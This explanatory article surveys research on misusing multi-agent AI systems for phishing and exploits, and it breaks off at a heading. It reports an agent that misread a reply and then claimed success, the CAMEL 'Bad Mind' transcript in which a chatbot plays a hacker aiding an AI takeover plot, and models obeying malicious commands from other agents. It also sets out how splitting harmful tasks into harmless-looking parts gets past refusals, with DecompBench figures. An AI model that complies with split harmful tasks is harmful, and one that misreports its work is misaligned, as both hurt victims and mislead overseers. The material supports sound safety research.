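# Misuse of multi-agent AI systems to produce phishing emails and cyber-attack code

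## What agents, refusals, phishing and exploits are

Multi-agent AI systems are groups of AI programs that divide a job and pass results to one another. Companies build them for work that is too large for one program, such as research. People have also used them for crime and espionage, including phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords or money, and writing code that breaks into computers. The public cases range from a 2023 experiment, in which two chatbots played roles and one instructed the other, to attacks that governments were warning about in December 2026. They include a 2025 espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. Large AI companies train their models to decline requests for help with phishing or break-ins. The worry about multi-agent systems is that each program may have too little information about the whole job to decline its part.

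### From a chatbot to a team of agents

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce more text. In a chatbot, a person types a message, the model writes a reply, and nothing further happens until the person types again. An agent is a language model that has a goal and tools, and acts in steps without a person approving each one. Most of the difference between a chatbot and an agent is in the software around the model, which developers call scaffolding. The model outputs an action, such as a web search. The scaffolding runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, the model produces the next action, and the cycle repeats until the job is done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, lists memory, a computer interface and a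 web browser among the usual tools.

A single agent asked to plan a three-day conference for 200 people could do each part of the task in turn. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide the task and pass messages or results to one another. Commonly, a lead agent breaks the goal into parts, assigns each part to a sub-agent and collects the results. One sub-agent compares venues, another looks up trains for the speakers, and a third prices the lunches. The third needs the dates, the headcount and the number of vegetarians, but it doesn't need the conference's topic and may never receive it.

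This narrowness comes from the design, even if nobody intends it. A model works only from its context, which is the instructions, earlier messages and tool results it has as input at the time. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering account by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a system in which each sub-agent has a separate context and sends condensed findings to a lead agent. This design helped with wide searches. A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. One question asked for the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The team found them by dividing the search among its sub-agents, while the single agent ran slow searches one at a time and failed.

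Some of that advantage comes from processing more text. Anthropic found that its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models process, as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. In a separate test of web browsing, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. But early versions of the multi-agent system launched 50 sub-agents for simple questions, and vague instructions led sub-agents to repeat one another's searches. Anthropic thought the approach was a poor fit for work whose parts depend heavily on each other, which in its view included most programming. These results come from mid-2025 models, and newer ones may coordinate better.

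### Phishing, exploits and the stages of an attack

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to make people give up credentials or money, or install harmful software. Several definitions in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, are narrower and mention only the theft of information. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a guide from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes phishing as email to large numbers of people that asks for sensitive details or steers them to a fake website. Spear phishing targets a particular person. It takes more work because the attacker has to research the target and tailor the message, and the NCSC warns that preparing a targeted attack can take months. If AI changes the economics of phishing, it will most likely do so by changing how much work this research and tailoring takes.

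An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner did not permit. Security specialists call the flaw a vulnerability, or a zero-day if the software's maker does not yet know about it. Exploits for such flaws take skill to develop, but NCSC observes that once defenders discover an exploit in use, it usually becomes a common tool that others can use, sometimes within a few days.

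Phishing and exploits are each one part of a cyber attack, which the NCSC's simplified model divides into four stages. In the survey stage, the attacker gathers information about a target and looks for weaknesses. In the delivery stage, they get into a position to use a weakness, for example by sending an email. In the breach stage, they use it to gain unauthorised access. In the "affect" stage, they do what they came to do, such as stealing data or disrupting a business. Phishing belongs mostly to the delivery stage and exploits to the breach stage, so a system that does one of them well has not necessarily carried out an attack.

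### How models come to refuse

A refusal is a response in which a model declines a request as harmful. Models learn to refuse through training. In the first and longest stage, a model learns patterns from an enormous body of text, which can include a good deal about crime and computer security. Developers then train it further on human judgements, rewarding the answers that people rate well. They also use adversarial training, in which they construct inputs designed to draw out forbidden answers and train the model to handle them properly. This method's weakness is that developers need an example of a failure before they can train against it. Bengio and colleagues mention one project that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

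Companies therefore add a second layer, a classifier, which is a separate program that scores requests or answers for signs of misuse. Anthropic builds its classifiers by prompting or retraining Claude models to detect particular breaches of its rules as they happen. OpenAI, the maker of the GPT models, also uses both layers. It trains models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and runs automated monitors that look for suspicious activity. It warns that security professionals may trigger these monitors too. Developers choose how cautious to make a classifier. Anthropic says its classifiers block a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests to be surer of catching the harmful ones, and it set a wider margin for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

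Both layers assess only the text they receive. A polite reminder about an overdue invoice is fraud if the invoice doesn't exist, but a request to draft one may read the same as a legitimate request. A model might notice the problem if it saw more of the surrounding conversation, but without that context it has no reason to refuse. A person can exploit this by dividing a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, a practice that research papers call decomposition. Bengio and colleagues list it among the ways researchers have circumvented current safeguards. A person can split a task by hand with an ordinary chatbot, but a multi-agent system splits every task it receives, including innocent ones. The separate contexts that let a team of research agents work quickly can also leave a sub-agent without the information it would need to refuse.

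Refusals also have a more basic limit with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's monitoring. Company classifiers don't cover a copy on a user's own machine, and users can remove many of the safeguards added during training.

### When a defender and an attacker send the same request

Security work is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge and tools serve protection and attack. Organisations hire penetration testers to simulate attacks on their systems, then fix the flaws the testers find. The NCSC guide noted a decade ago that attackers use the testers' tools too. AI skills are also dual-use, because an AI system that can find software flaws helps whoever finds them first, whether attacker or defender. In a US government contest to build AI systems that find flaws in real software, one system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had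 planted, Bengio and colleagues report.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how responses to the same request varied with the user's level of access. The request was for a working example of an exploit for a published flaw, which a defender might use to check a repair. When an ordinary user asked, either a classifier flagged the conversation or the model declined and offered safer help. When a defender vetted by OpenAI asked, the model wrote the exploit. The model refused the vetted defender's follow-up request to try the exploit on a live system, and only a more permissive model in limited preview carried it out. OpenAI says that wider access will require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have authorisation. An attacker can lie about all of these in a request, so the company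 checks users' identities.

Anthropic has taken the same approach. In mid-2026 it divided the security requests it blocked into two groups. Prohibited uses, such as developing ransomware, have almost no defensive purpose. High-risk dual uses, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, do have a defensive purpose, but the company also blocked these unless the user had an exemption. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised in October 2026, anyone may use its generally available models to look for flaws in their own code, but classifiers may interrupt the analysis of malicious software or the testing of exploits. Verified professionals can apply for one of three levels of wider access, and the company and the US government together review every applicant for the highest level.

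So how readily a model refuses is partly a setting, which companies adjust for different customers and change from month to month. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI delayed one model because of its hacking ability, and three days later released another, for vetted users only, that it had trained to refuse fewer high-risk security requests. A refusal rate from an experiment therefore applies only to the model and level of access tested, and may be out of date within months. A higher rate is also not always better. Bengio and colleagues point out that blunt restrictions hamper defenders, while attackers can switch to open-weight models.

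### Misuse, hijacking and unintended harm

Agents can do damage through misuse, hijacking or malfunction, which news reports often conflate. In the conference planner example, if the organiser sets the agents to sending false invoices to the delegates, that is misuse, because the person running the system wants the harm. If a stranger hides instructions on a hotel's web page, and the venue agent reads the page and sends the stranger the guest list, that is hijacking, and the organiser is a victim. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection, and Bengio and colleagues treat it as an attack on AI systems, separate from attacks that people carry out with AI. If an agent sends the guest list to the wrong caterer by mistake, Bengio and colleagues classify the failure as a malfunction, because nobody wanted the result. They warn that in multi-agent systems one agent's error can spread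 to the others and grow.

Hijacking, mistakes and misuse need different remedies. An agent that ignores instructions from strangers is harder to hijack, which benefits both the organiser and the model's developer. Better reliability reduces mistakes. Neither does much about misuse, since a more obedient and dependable agent is also more useful to a fraudster. The obstacles to misuse are refusal, monitoring by the company that runs the model, and the intended victim's defences.

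### Two questions about several agents

Using several agents could make refusals less or more likely. A sub-agent that sees only a small, ordinary-looking part of a harmful task has little reason to decline it. But the lead agent still needs to know the goal in order to divide it, and its refusal can end the job before any sub-agent starts. Each additional agent also adds another point at which a model may object. Which effect is larger depends on the models and the task, and can be determined only by comparing how often the models decline the same harmful goal when it is given whole and when it is divided.

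Uplift is the usual term for how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. An uplift study measures this by giving some people an AI system and others only a baseline, such as ordinary internet access, and setting both groups the same task. Reports of real attacks have no such comparison group. Bengio and colleagues judge it very likely that AI contributed to the recent rise in phishing, but consider its part in the growth of data theft limited and probably secondary to other causes. They add that a rise in recorded attacks may partly reflect better detection. Studies of multi-agent systems also need to compare several agents with one agent that has the same model and computing budget. Otherwise, an experimenter may credit teamwork with what more computation would have achieved anyway.

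A group of agents might refuse nothing and still fail because it loses track of what it has done, or it might be highly skilled but refuse the first request. When Bengio and colleagues published their survey in February 2026, limited skill was still a constraint. Agents ran irrelevant commands and could not recover from simple errors without human help, and nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out from start to finish on its own.

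## The CAMEL role-play experiment of 2023

In 2023, researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia had two chatbots talk to each other to see whether they could finish tasks on their own. Most of the tasks were ordinary office work or programming. In one, however, a chatbot playing a powerful AI instructed another, playing a hacker, to help it take over the world, and the second chatbot complied. The transcript is an early public example of one AI program directing another towards phishing and break-ins, though it contains very little that an attacker could use.

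### Two chatbots with assigned roles

In *CAMEL* (2023), Li, Hammoud and colleagues had one chatbot instruct another, in place of a person. Chatbots could do complex work, but only if a person gave them good instructions, and somebody who knows nothing about trading will struggle to direct a chatbot to write trading software.

To start a CAMEL session, a person supplies a rough idea and picks two roles. A separate model expands the idea into a specific task. One chatbot, the "AI user", then gives one instruction at a time, and the other, the "AI assistant", answers each with a solution and a request for the next instruction. The AI user receives the whole conversation so far as input and ends the session by marking the task complete. Both roles ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model. The paper calls the chatbots agents, but in the main experiments they had no tools and only exchanged text.

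The paper's main example pairs a stock trader with a programmer. The trader asks for software that reads social media posts about a company and buys or sells its shares based on the mood of the posts. The programmer answers every instruction with code or commands, and the trader eventually declares the task done. The code still needs a human programmer to fix it, because its last function calls an earlier one in two incompatible ways and would stop with an error when run.

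In other failed sessions, the assistant started giving orders and the user followed them, or the assistant promised to do something and never did it. Some pairs thanked each other or said goodbye over and over, and occasionally remarked that they were stuck in a loop but could not leave it. Li and colleagues capped conversations at 40 messages, partly to limit the cost.

When the pairs worked, people usually preferred their solutions to a single reply from gpt-3.5-turbo. On 100 tasks, human judges preferred the pairs' solutions in 76.3% of 453 responses and the single reply in 10.4%. The pairs also used far more computation, which may explain part of their advantage.

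### The "Bad Mind" transcript

In the appendix, the trading session is headed "The Good Mind" and the next session "The Bad Mind". The idea for the second session was to take control of the world. The model that writes the tasks turned this into a plot in which a hacker helps an artificial general intelligence (AGI) disable the major powers' communication systems and then rule over the chaos. An AGI is a hypothetical AI that could match people at nearly any intellectual task. In this session it was only a role, and its character gave the instructions that the hacker, as the assistant, carried out.

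The hacker refused none of the transcript's nine instructions, though its last answer breaks off at the model's length limit. Told at the start to get into the communication systems, it named phishing emails and fake login pages as ways to obtain passwords. It had no means of sending emails or building pages, so it described what could be done. Two instructions later, it outlined an attack in eight short items. The outline is generic and has much the same content as the NCSC's public guide to the stages of a cyber attack.

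The transcript contains no finished email and no code. The hacker does not name an organisation, person, piece of software or particular flaw, and the closest thing to a target is a list of eight countries. The programmer in the trading session, by comparison, wrote code throughout. This difference may be due more to the instructions than to the model's caution, since the AGI character asked for plans and strategies but never for an email or a program. It is unknown whether the hacker would have supplied them if asked.

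Only three of the nine instructions concern the break-in. The other six deal with how the AGI would rule. The hacker suggested using propaganda and force against opponents, but also good public relations, recruiting talented people and cooperating with regulators. Towards the end, the AGI character asked how to spare humanity lasting harm from the blackout and how to keep its own rule ethical, and the hacker recommended an independent oversight board.

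CAMEL's standard template told the assistant to decline instructions that it could not carry out for moral or legal reasons, and Li and colleagues wrote that this line prevents harmful and illegal output. If the "Bad Mind" session used the line, it had no visible effect. The paper doesn't state whether the session used it, although the hacker's replies follow the template's fixed format.

The researchers treated the transcript as a warning. They wrote in the appendix that existing models were "not fully tuned to be harmless" and that malicious users could easily exploit them. They advised against using models trained on the CAMEL data for anything but research. Li and colleagues also generated a larger "Misalignment" dataset of simulated malicious applications, which they said demonstrates the risks of "an unaligned autonomous agent system". The main paper gives no refusal rate for this dataset.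 The description also blurs the distinction between misuse and misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The "Bad Mind" session simulated misuse, despite its AGI character, because the goal came from the idea that started the session and not from either chatbot.

### What one transcript can show

The transcript shows that gpt-3.5-turbo could go along with a hacking plot when another chatbot gave the instructions and both had fictional roles. It is a single example the researchers chose to print. They don't report how many such sessions they ran or how many ended in a refusal, so nobody can calculate how often the model complied.

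The CAMEL example also lacks a comparison with a direct request. Isolating the effect of the role-play would require testing the same request from a person and from a chatbot, each with and without the fictional roles, and repeating each of these four versions many times. CAMEL includes only a single run of one version, the chatbot's request with the roles. The model playing the hacker may have complied because of the story, because of the second chatbot, or because the goal was so far-fetched that the request looked like fiction. It may also have been willing to give such general answers to anyone who asked. No one measured how much the transcript would help an attacker.

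Both chatbots received the full task, including the goal of world domination, before they started, so missing context does not explain the hacker chatbot's answers. The transcript therefore provides no evidence about how often chatbots refuse tasks that are split into parts. The cover story also differed from the one used in the 2025 espionage campaign, whose operators posed as security testers.

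### Do models refuse agents as readily as people?

CAMEL left open whether an AI model will follow an instruction from another AI program that it would refuse from a person. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 produced conflicting results, probably because they measured different things.

The most direct comparison, *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), found that models are more cautious with AI agents than with humans. It tested 24 models from American and Chinese developers on requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's, such as winning a promotion at a superior's expense. Each request had two versions, one from a human user and one from a user that said it was an AI agent. Control requests shifted no power but touched on matters that models often decline, such as dark fiction or an explanation of how a type of scam works.

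Models refused requests from the agent more often than requests from people in every category. The odds of refusal, meaning refusals divided by acceptances, roughly doubled for requests about power and rose by a factor of 1.43 for the controls. A model that refuses 20 out of 100 requests from people would therefore refuse about 33 out of 100 from the agent if they were about power, and about 26 if they were controls. For requests about power, the effect was also stronger in more capable models.

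The "Bad Mind" plot resembles the requests that the models in this experiment resisted most, which were bids to take power from a whole society. When the user was human, the models refused 41.3% of these requests, compared with 13.8% of bids to take power from an individual. They refused more often when the user said it was an AI, though the increase was smaller than for bids against individuals. A 2026 model might therefore refuse CAMEL's AGI character, although gpt-3.5-turbo did not.

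That is an extrapolation, however, because Martorell and colleagues sent single messages to models without tools, and the requests about power involved no harmful or illegal methods. They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which lowered refusal on average in a preliminary check of eight models. The extra caution depends on the agent saying it is an AI, and the researchers note that their result could be read as an incentive for agents to pose as humans.

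CAMEL's AGI character was also in charge of the conversation, and rank seems to matter a little. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave pairs of chatbots unequal roles, such as a school principal and a teacher, and had one make an unsafe request to the other. All six models complied more often when the request came from the higher-ranking role, by 2 to 3.7 percentage points. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 5.2% to 7.4%. The models still refused the great majority of requests from either rank, and some requests were mild, such as one for a dirty joke. No human made any of the requests, so the experiment doesn't compare the effect of requests from chatbots with that of requests from people.

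Other results point the opposite way from PowerBench. *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026), by El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, covers 3,464 interactions in which models handled personal data. The odds of a leak were 3.7 times as high when the researchers described the recipient as an AI agent rather than a human. Describing the recipient as a technically minded human also made the models less careful, so part of the effect may come from technical language in general. Protecting personal data is different from refusing to help with an attack, but *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports that every model tested carried out malicious commands from another agent, including models that had resisted the same commands from people.

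One way to reconcile these findings is to suppose that a model reacts more to the cues in a message than to its sender. A request for power from a stranger that says it is an AI contains warning signs, but most instructions in a multi-agent system are routine parts of a job and contain none.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. The researchers tested computer-operating agents on 300 tasks in which the user's instruction was harmless but following it could do damage, for example because a website was a phishing page. Each system had three attempts at each task and failed if any attempt ended in harm. Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed on 73.0% of the tasks alone and on 92.7% as a sub-agent under a GPT-5 lead agent. With Sonnet in both roles, the failure rate was about 91%. Nearly all the refusals in these teams came from the lead agent,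 before it assigned any work.

To find the cause, Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when working alone but not as a sub-agent. They then gave Sonnet, working alone, the lead agent's complete list of subtasks instead of the user's original instruction. Its failure rate was 79.1%, compared with 27.9% with the original wording. Neither condition included a lead agent, so the rise must have come from how the list presented the job. The researchers had picked these tasks because the contrast was sharp, and the gap across all 300 would probably be smaller. The users also meant no harm, so the figures measure how often an agent overlooks a danger, which may differ from how often it refuses a user who intends harm.

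## Experiments that compare whole tasks with split tasks

A person who wants to misuse AI can split a job between different models as well as between copies of one model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt argued in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024; final version published in 2025 at ICML, a machine learning conference) that companies underestimate this risk because they test each model alone before release. In later experiments, researchers gave agents the same harmful goal both whole and in parts, and a few experiments compared single agents with teams.

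### A capable model that refuses and a weaker one that complies

The most capable models usually refuse harmful requests, while weaker open-weight models often comply but do the work badly. Jones and colleagues pointed out that many harmful jobs combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy, harmful one. The capable model can do the difficult part without being tricked into breaking its developer's rules, and the weaker model can do the rest.

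The researchers formally defined an attacker as having a set of models and a goal, written as a test that equals 1 if an output is the harmful item they want and 0 if it isn't. On each turn, the attacker chooses a model and sends it a prompt, and can draw on all earlier outputs when doing so. The attacker wins if any output passes the test within a fixed number of turns. If the set contains only one model, this is the ordinary safety test that companies already run. The definition also requires that the attacker can't produce the item unaided, because otherwise they could win by asking a model to copy it.

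The experiments covered four kinds of task: programs with a deliberate security flaw, scripts for hacking, explicit images, and tweets meant to turn particular people against a politician. On 300 tasks that called for a flawed program, Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, succeeded 2.0% of the time alone, and Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, never did. Together they succeeded 42.7% of the time. On 130 hacking scripts, the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B succeeded 10.8% of the time alone, Opus 1.5%, and the two together 21.5%. Two image generators each produced the explicit images at most 2% of the time from a single request, but together they succeeded between 14% and 54% of the time, depending on the type of scene.

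The gain varied between model pairs. On flawed programs, Opus's help raised the success rate of the small open-weight model Mistral 7B from 24.3% to 49.7%. Mixtral rose only from 25.3% to 31.3% with Opus, and gained nothing from the smaller Claude 3 Haiku.

Splitting a task might help even without a second model, so Jones and colleagues also gave all the parts to the same model. This usually made little difference. On flawed programs, Llama 2 70B rose from 2.0% to 3.3%, Mistral 7B and Mixtral did worse than with a single request, and Opus stayed at zero. Haiku was a partial exception and rose from 3.8% to 10.8% on hacking scripts. Most of the gain in these experiments therefore came from adding a second model with different strengths. Agents that all run on one well-trained model would not have that advantage.

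GPT-4 judged whether the programs and scripts worked, and some of the researchers found the code hard to assess without AI help. GPT-4 also simulated the readers of the tweets, so the experiment did not measure real people's opinions. The researchers made only limited attempts to get the capable models to break their rules, and they suspected that a stronger attempt would have let a single model do some of the tasks. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Jones and colleagues expected the problem to grow, because success generally rose as either model improved. Better open-weight models are more useful partners, but they also reduce an attacker's need for the capable model.

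### Tests before release

If Jones and colleagues are right, a model that never produces harmful material in a company's thorough tests could still make such material easier to produce once released. They recommended testing a model in combination with others that attackers can already get, and repeating the tests after release because every new model from any developer creates new combinations.

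That demand is hard to meet because a company can't test its model alongside one that doesn't exist yet, and its own model's part of the job may be ordinary programming that the company doesn't want to forbid. Jones and colleagues gave the example of a model that is only good at explaining information, such as summarising server logs. It could help a weaker model understand a complicated system, but it could also help defenders notice an intruder.

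Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, had already made a more general argument, with phishing as their first example. A phishing email, such as a reminder about an invoice that doesn't exist, can read like ordinary office mail, and the model may never receive the harmful page it links to. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. They concluded that defences against misuse should be mainly outside the model, for example filters that scan incoming email and block known malicious links. They made an exception for material that is harmful regardless of how it is used, such as sexual images of children.

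They also wanted testing to serve a different purpose. In their view, testers should assume that people can misuse a model, and should look for early warning of attackers' new abilities. They preferred outside testers because a developer that discovers a misuse it cannot prevent would have to admit that it is releasing the model anyway, so it has a reason not to look.

Their argument is strongest for a model that writes one email and is given no other part of the job. An agent that researches the target, writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has much more evidence of fraud. How much refusals can achieve therefore depends on how much of the job any one model receives.

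### DecompBench

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) measures how much difference splitting a task makes to agents that act through tools. Its benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace with a database, a code repository, file storage and staff chat. Nearly half involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. The others include data theft, sabotage, harassment and social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access). An agent received each task either as one request or as a series of parts, six on average.

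The researchers designed the tasks to be split. Each whole task had to be plainly harmful, require several dependent steps, and be too hard for a weak model without safeguards. Each part had to look harmless alone. To check this last condition, they gave all 1,522 parts without context to three classifiers, which labelled about 97% harmless.

In split tasks, the researchers cleared the agent's conversation history after each part to imitate an attacker who uses several accounts. The agent could build on earlier work only through the changes it had made to the workplace's systems.

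Each task has about four pass-or-fail checks, and full success means passing all of them. Three-quarters of the checks apply fixed rules to the state of the systems afterwards, such as whether a particular database row exists. GPT-4o judged the rest, such as whether a forged document was plausible, and agreed with one of the researchers on 91% of a sample.

| Model running the agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Full success, whole | Full success, split |
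|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Six of the seven agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of whole tasks but only 5.5% to 16.6% of split ones. They fully succeeded on at most 2.8% of whole tasks and on 42.7% to 68.3% of split ones. The seventh agent, which ran on the small open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused few tasks even when they were whole. Refusals fell in all eight categories of harm. The figures for GPT-5-mini, Haiku and Qwen are averages of three runs, while the others come from a single run.

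GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Haiku. The larger models also refused more split tasks, but the extra refusals can explain at most about half of the gap in completed tasks between the two OpenAI models and a third of the gap between the two Anthropic models. Kothamasu and colleagues read records of the runs and attributed the larger models' lower success to overthinking.

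The effect was smaller on tasks that other researchers had designed. On the 365 tasks of an earlier benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, splitting reduced GPT-5-mini's refusals from 46.0% to 24.4% and raised its success rate from 32.6% to 48.5%. Kothamasu and colleagues suggest that their design removes signs of harm from the parts more effectively. If so, DecompBench measures refusal under conditions that favour the attacker, and an attacker whose goal is harder to divide cleanly would probably meet more refusals. Splitting is sometimes unnecessary. On 99 malicious tasks from a third benchmark, OpenAgentSafety, three agents each completed between 30% and 66% without any splitting.

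### How often an agent refuses a single part

In DecompBench, a refusal of any part counts as a refusal of the task, so the agents refused individual parts less often than the table might suggest. Suppose an agent refuses each part with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it refuses none of six parts is (1 − *p*)⁶, and the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this equals 16.6%:

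1 − (1 − *p*)⁶ = 0.166, so 1 − *p* = 0.834^(1/6) ≈ 0.970, and *p* ≈ 3%.

For GLM-5.3, which refused 5.5% of split tasks, the same calculation gives about 0.9% per part.

The estimate assumes that parts of the same task are independent. That is unlikely to be fully true, but it makes little difference unless refusals cluster within tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 16.6% means it refused 42 tasks, each with at least one refused part, so it refused at least 42 of the 1,522 parts, or 2.8%. If it tends to refuse several parts of the same task, the true rate is higher.

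By the same formula, an agent would have to refuse about 32% of the parts to refuse 90% of six-part tasks. Since classifiers label nearly all the parts harmless, it would probably also refuse much ordinary office work. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to a model that refuses to write emails applies here too.

Longer tasks give a model more chances to refuse. If it refuses 3% of parts, about 31% of twelve-part tasks and 60% of thirty-part tasks would include at least one refusal. But a person who is refused may try again or switch to a model that refuses less, so one refusal in a long series is a weaker obstacle than a refusal of the whole job. It may be more useful as a warning sign to a company that examines many requests together.

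### Easier work as well as fewer refusals

Kothamasu and colleagues also gave the whole tasks to a small version of Llama 3.1 without its safety training. It never refused, but it completed none of the tasks and passed only 5.9% of the individual checks. The tasks therefore required skill, and an attacker could not have completed them just by using a weak model without safeguards.

Splitting probably made the tasks easier too. GPT-4o had worked out the series of parts in advance, so the agents had less planning to do. GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 together accepted 43 whole tasks but completed none of them. The same models completed between 43% and 64% of split tasks.

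The results for Qwen3-Coder-30B also suggest that part of the rise in success came from help with planning. The model completed 15.7% of the whole tasks. If it had refused none of them and done equally well on those it had refused, it would have completed about 21%, but it completed 32.0% of the split tasks. This comparison is rough, because the tasks it refused may have been easier or harder than the others. Running the Llama model without safety training on the split tasks would help to separate the effect of planning help from that of fewer refusals.

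Even with this help, the agents often failed, mostly because they lacked skill. Across the seven agents, refusals accounted for 2.8% to 32.1% of the split tasks that did not fully succeed. In the other cases, the agents sent faulty commands, failed to find the right file, or produced unconvincing forgeries. One social engineering task required messages to three employees, and each reply contained information needed for the next step. GPT-5-mini misread one reply, carried the wrong value forward and reported success throughout.

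When GPT-5-mini failed in this way, its first error came in the last third of the series 57% of the time. Better agents will probably make fewer of these mistakes, so success on split tasks could rise even if refusal rates stay the same.

### From one agent to a team

DecompBench tested a single agent rather than a multi-agent system. The agent did every part of a task, with its history cleared between parts, which resembles using sub-agents that never communicate. GPT-4o had divided the tasks beforehand, so no lead agent had to accept the overall goal, and the refusal rates cover only the agents that received the parts.

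The benchmark is also limited as evidence about phishing and exploits. Only six of the 101 hand-written templates behind the tasks were for social engineering. The agents worked with a company's internal tools, so many tasks resemble an employee's abuse of access more than a break-in from outside. Real attackers, such as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign, do split tasks, but the benchmark can't show how often their requests would have been refused.

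In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave the same harmful requests to single agents and to teams in which every agent ran on the same model. GPT-4o attempted 100 web browser tasks, 160 coding tasks and 44 desktop computer tasks, and five other models attempted some or all of these. The researchers recorded whether each system refused during planning, refused later, took some harmful action, or completed the task.

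A team could be either safer or more dangerous than a single agent. GPT-4o completed 10% of the harmful browser tasks alone. With a lead agent and one sub-agent, it completed 3% to 5%, a drop that could be due to chance. With a lead agent and two to four specialised sub-agents, it completed 27% to 38%. These teams did only slightly better than the single agent on harmless browser tasks, so greater skill explains little of the increase.

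Most of the change came from the lead agent. In the teams with specialists, it refused 40% to 45% of the browser requests at the planning stage, compared with 75% for the single agent. The lead agent had the complete request, so missing context cannot explain why it refused less often. Something about assigning work to specialists seems to have made GPT-4o less cautious.

Ding and colleagues found a related effect in their tests with innocent users. A GPT-5 lead agent rejected 15 of 80 tasks when it had to hand over each task whole, but only five when it could split each task into up to ten pieces. They reasoned that a lead agent is more likely to notice the danger when it has to describe the whole task at once.

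On the coding tasks, sub-agents stopped some of the requests that the lead agent let through, but too few to make up for the lead agent refusing less often than a single agent. GPT-4o refused 84% of these requests at the planning stage when it worked alone, but only 14% to 26% in teams with specialists. The sub-agents in those teams then stopped another 32% to 39%. The teams still completed 17.5% to 25.6% of the harmful tasks, compared with 9.4% for the single agent.

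The choice of model mattered at least as much as the arrangement. GPT-5.4 never completed more than 3% of the browser tasks or about 1% of the coding tasks in any team. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 1% of the browser tasks alone and at most 7% in a team. Working in a team with two specialists raised the completion rate of the open-weight model Qwen3-VL from 9% to 40% and that of Llama 70B from 27% to 42%. GPT-5.4 completed a larger share of the desktop tasks, 11.4% alone and up to 15.9% in a team, but the difference between those two figures is only two tasks.

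GPT-5.4's results look much more reassuring than those of the recent models in DecompBench, most likely because Hagag and colleagues submitted each request whole, so a cautious model could refuse at the start. In DecompBench, no agent that worked on a split task received the whole request. A cautious lead agent is therefore a safeguard, but only when it receives the goal. Hagag and colleagues also did not mix capable and weaker models within a team, so their results don't show how far Jones and colleagues' findings about such combinations would apply to agents.

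If missing context is the main reason that sub-agents comply, more information should make them refuse more often. One result supports this. GPT-4o completed only 7% of the browser tasks in a team with no lead agent, where each agent could see the goal. But when every agent could see the full record of the team's work, GPT-4o's harmful completion rate rose in four of six comparisons, fell in one and stayed the same in one. In a summary of their paper, Hagag and colleagues wrote that they had expected the effects of team design to go in the same direction across settings, and could not fully explain why they didn't.

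A record of the steps may be a poor substitute for knowing the goal. For the 43 jobs they used to study lists of subtasks, Ding and colleagues also asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet to infer the user's original goal from the list and the opening screenshot. When Sonnet followed its own reconstructions of the goal, it caused harm in 86.1% of the jobs, which was no better than when it followed the list itself.

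*Structural Safety Generalisation in Agentic AI Setups* also shows large differences between models. It describes tests of five models on harmful queries spread over several files, read by either one agent or sub-agents. Qwen3.6-Plus remained robust in every condition, while DeepSeek V3.2 was vulnerable in a multi-agent condition. Gemma 4 became more vulnerable when a single agent read the files, but its harmful scores were close to zero when sub-agents read them.

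## Trials of AI-written phishing on people

The experiments on split tasks checked whether an agent had finished its work. A phishing email also has to fool someone, which researchers can measure only by sending people emails or asking how they would react. News reports on this research often merge three claims: that AI writes convincing phishing emails, that agents make personalised emails cheap enough to send to thousands of people, and that several agents do this better than one. The trials support the first two, with reservations, but the evidence on the third comes mainly from a simulation without human participants.

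### The 2024 trial behind the 54% figure

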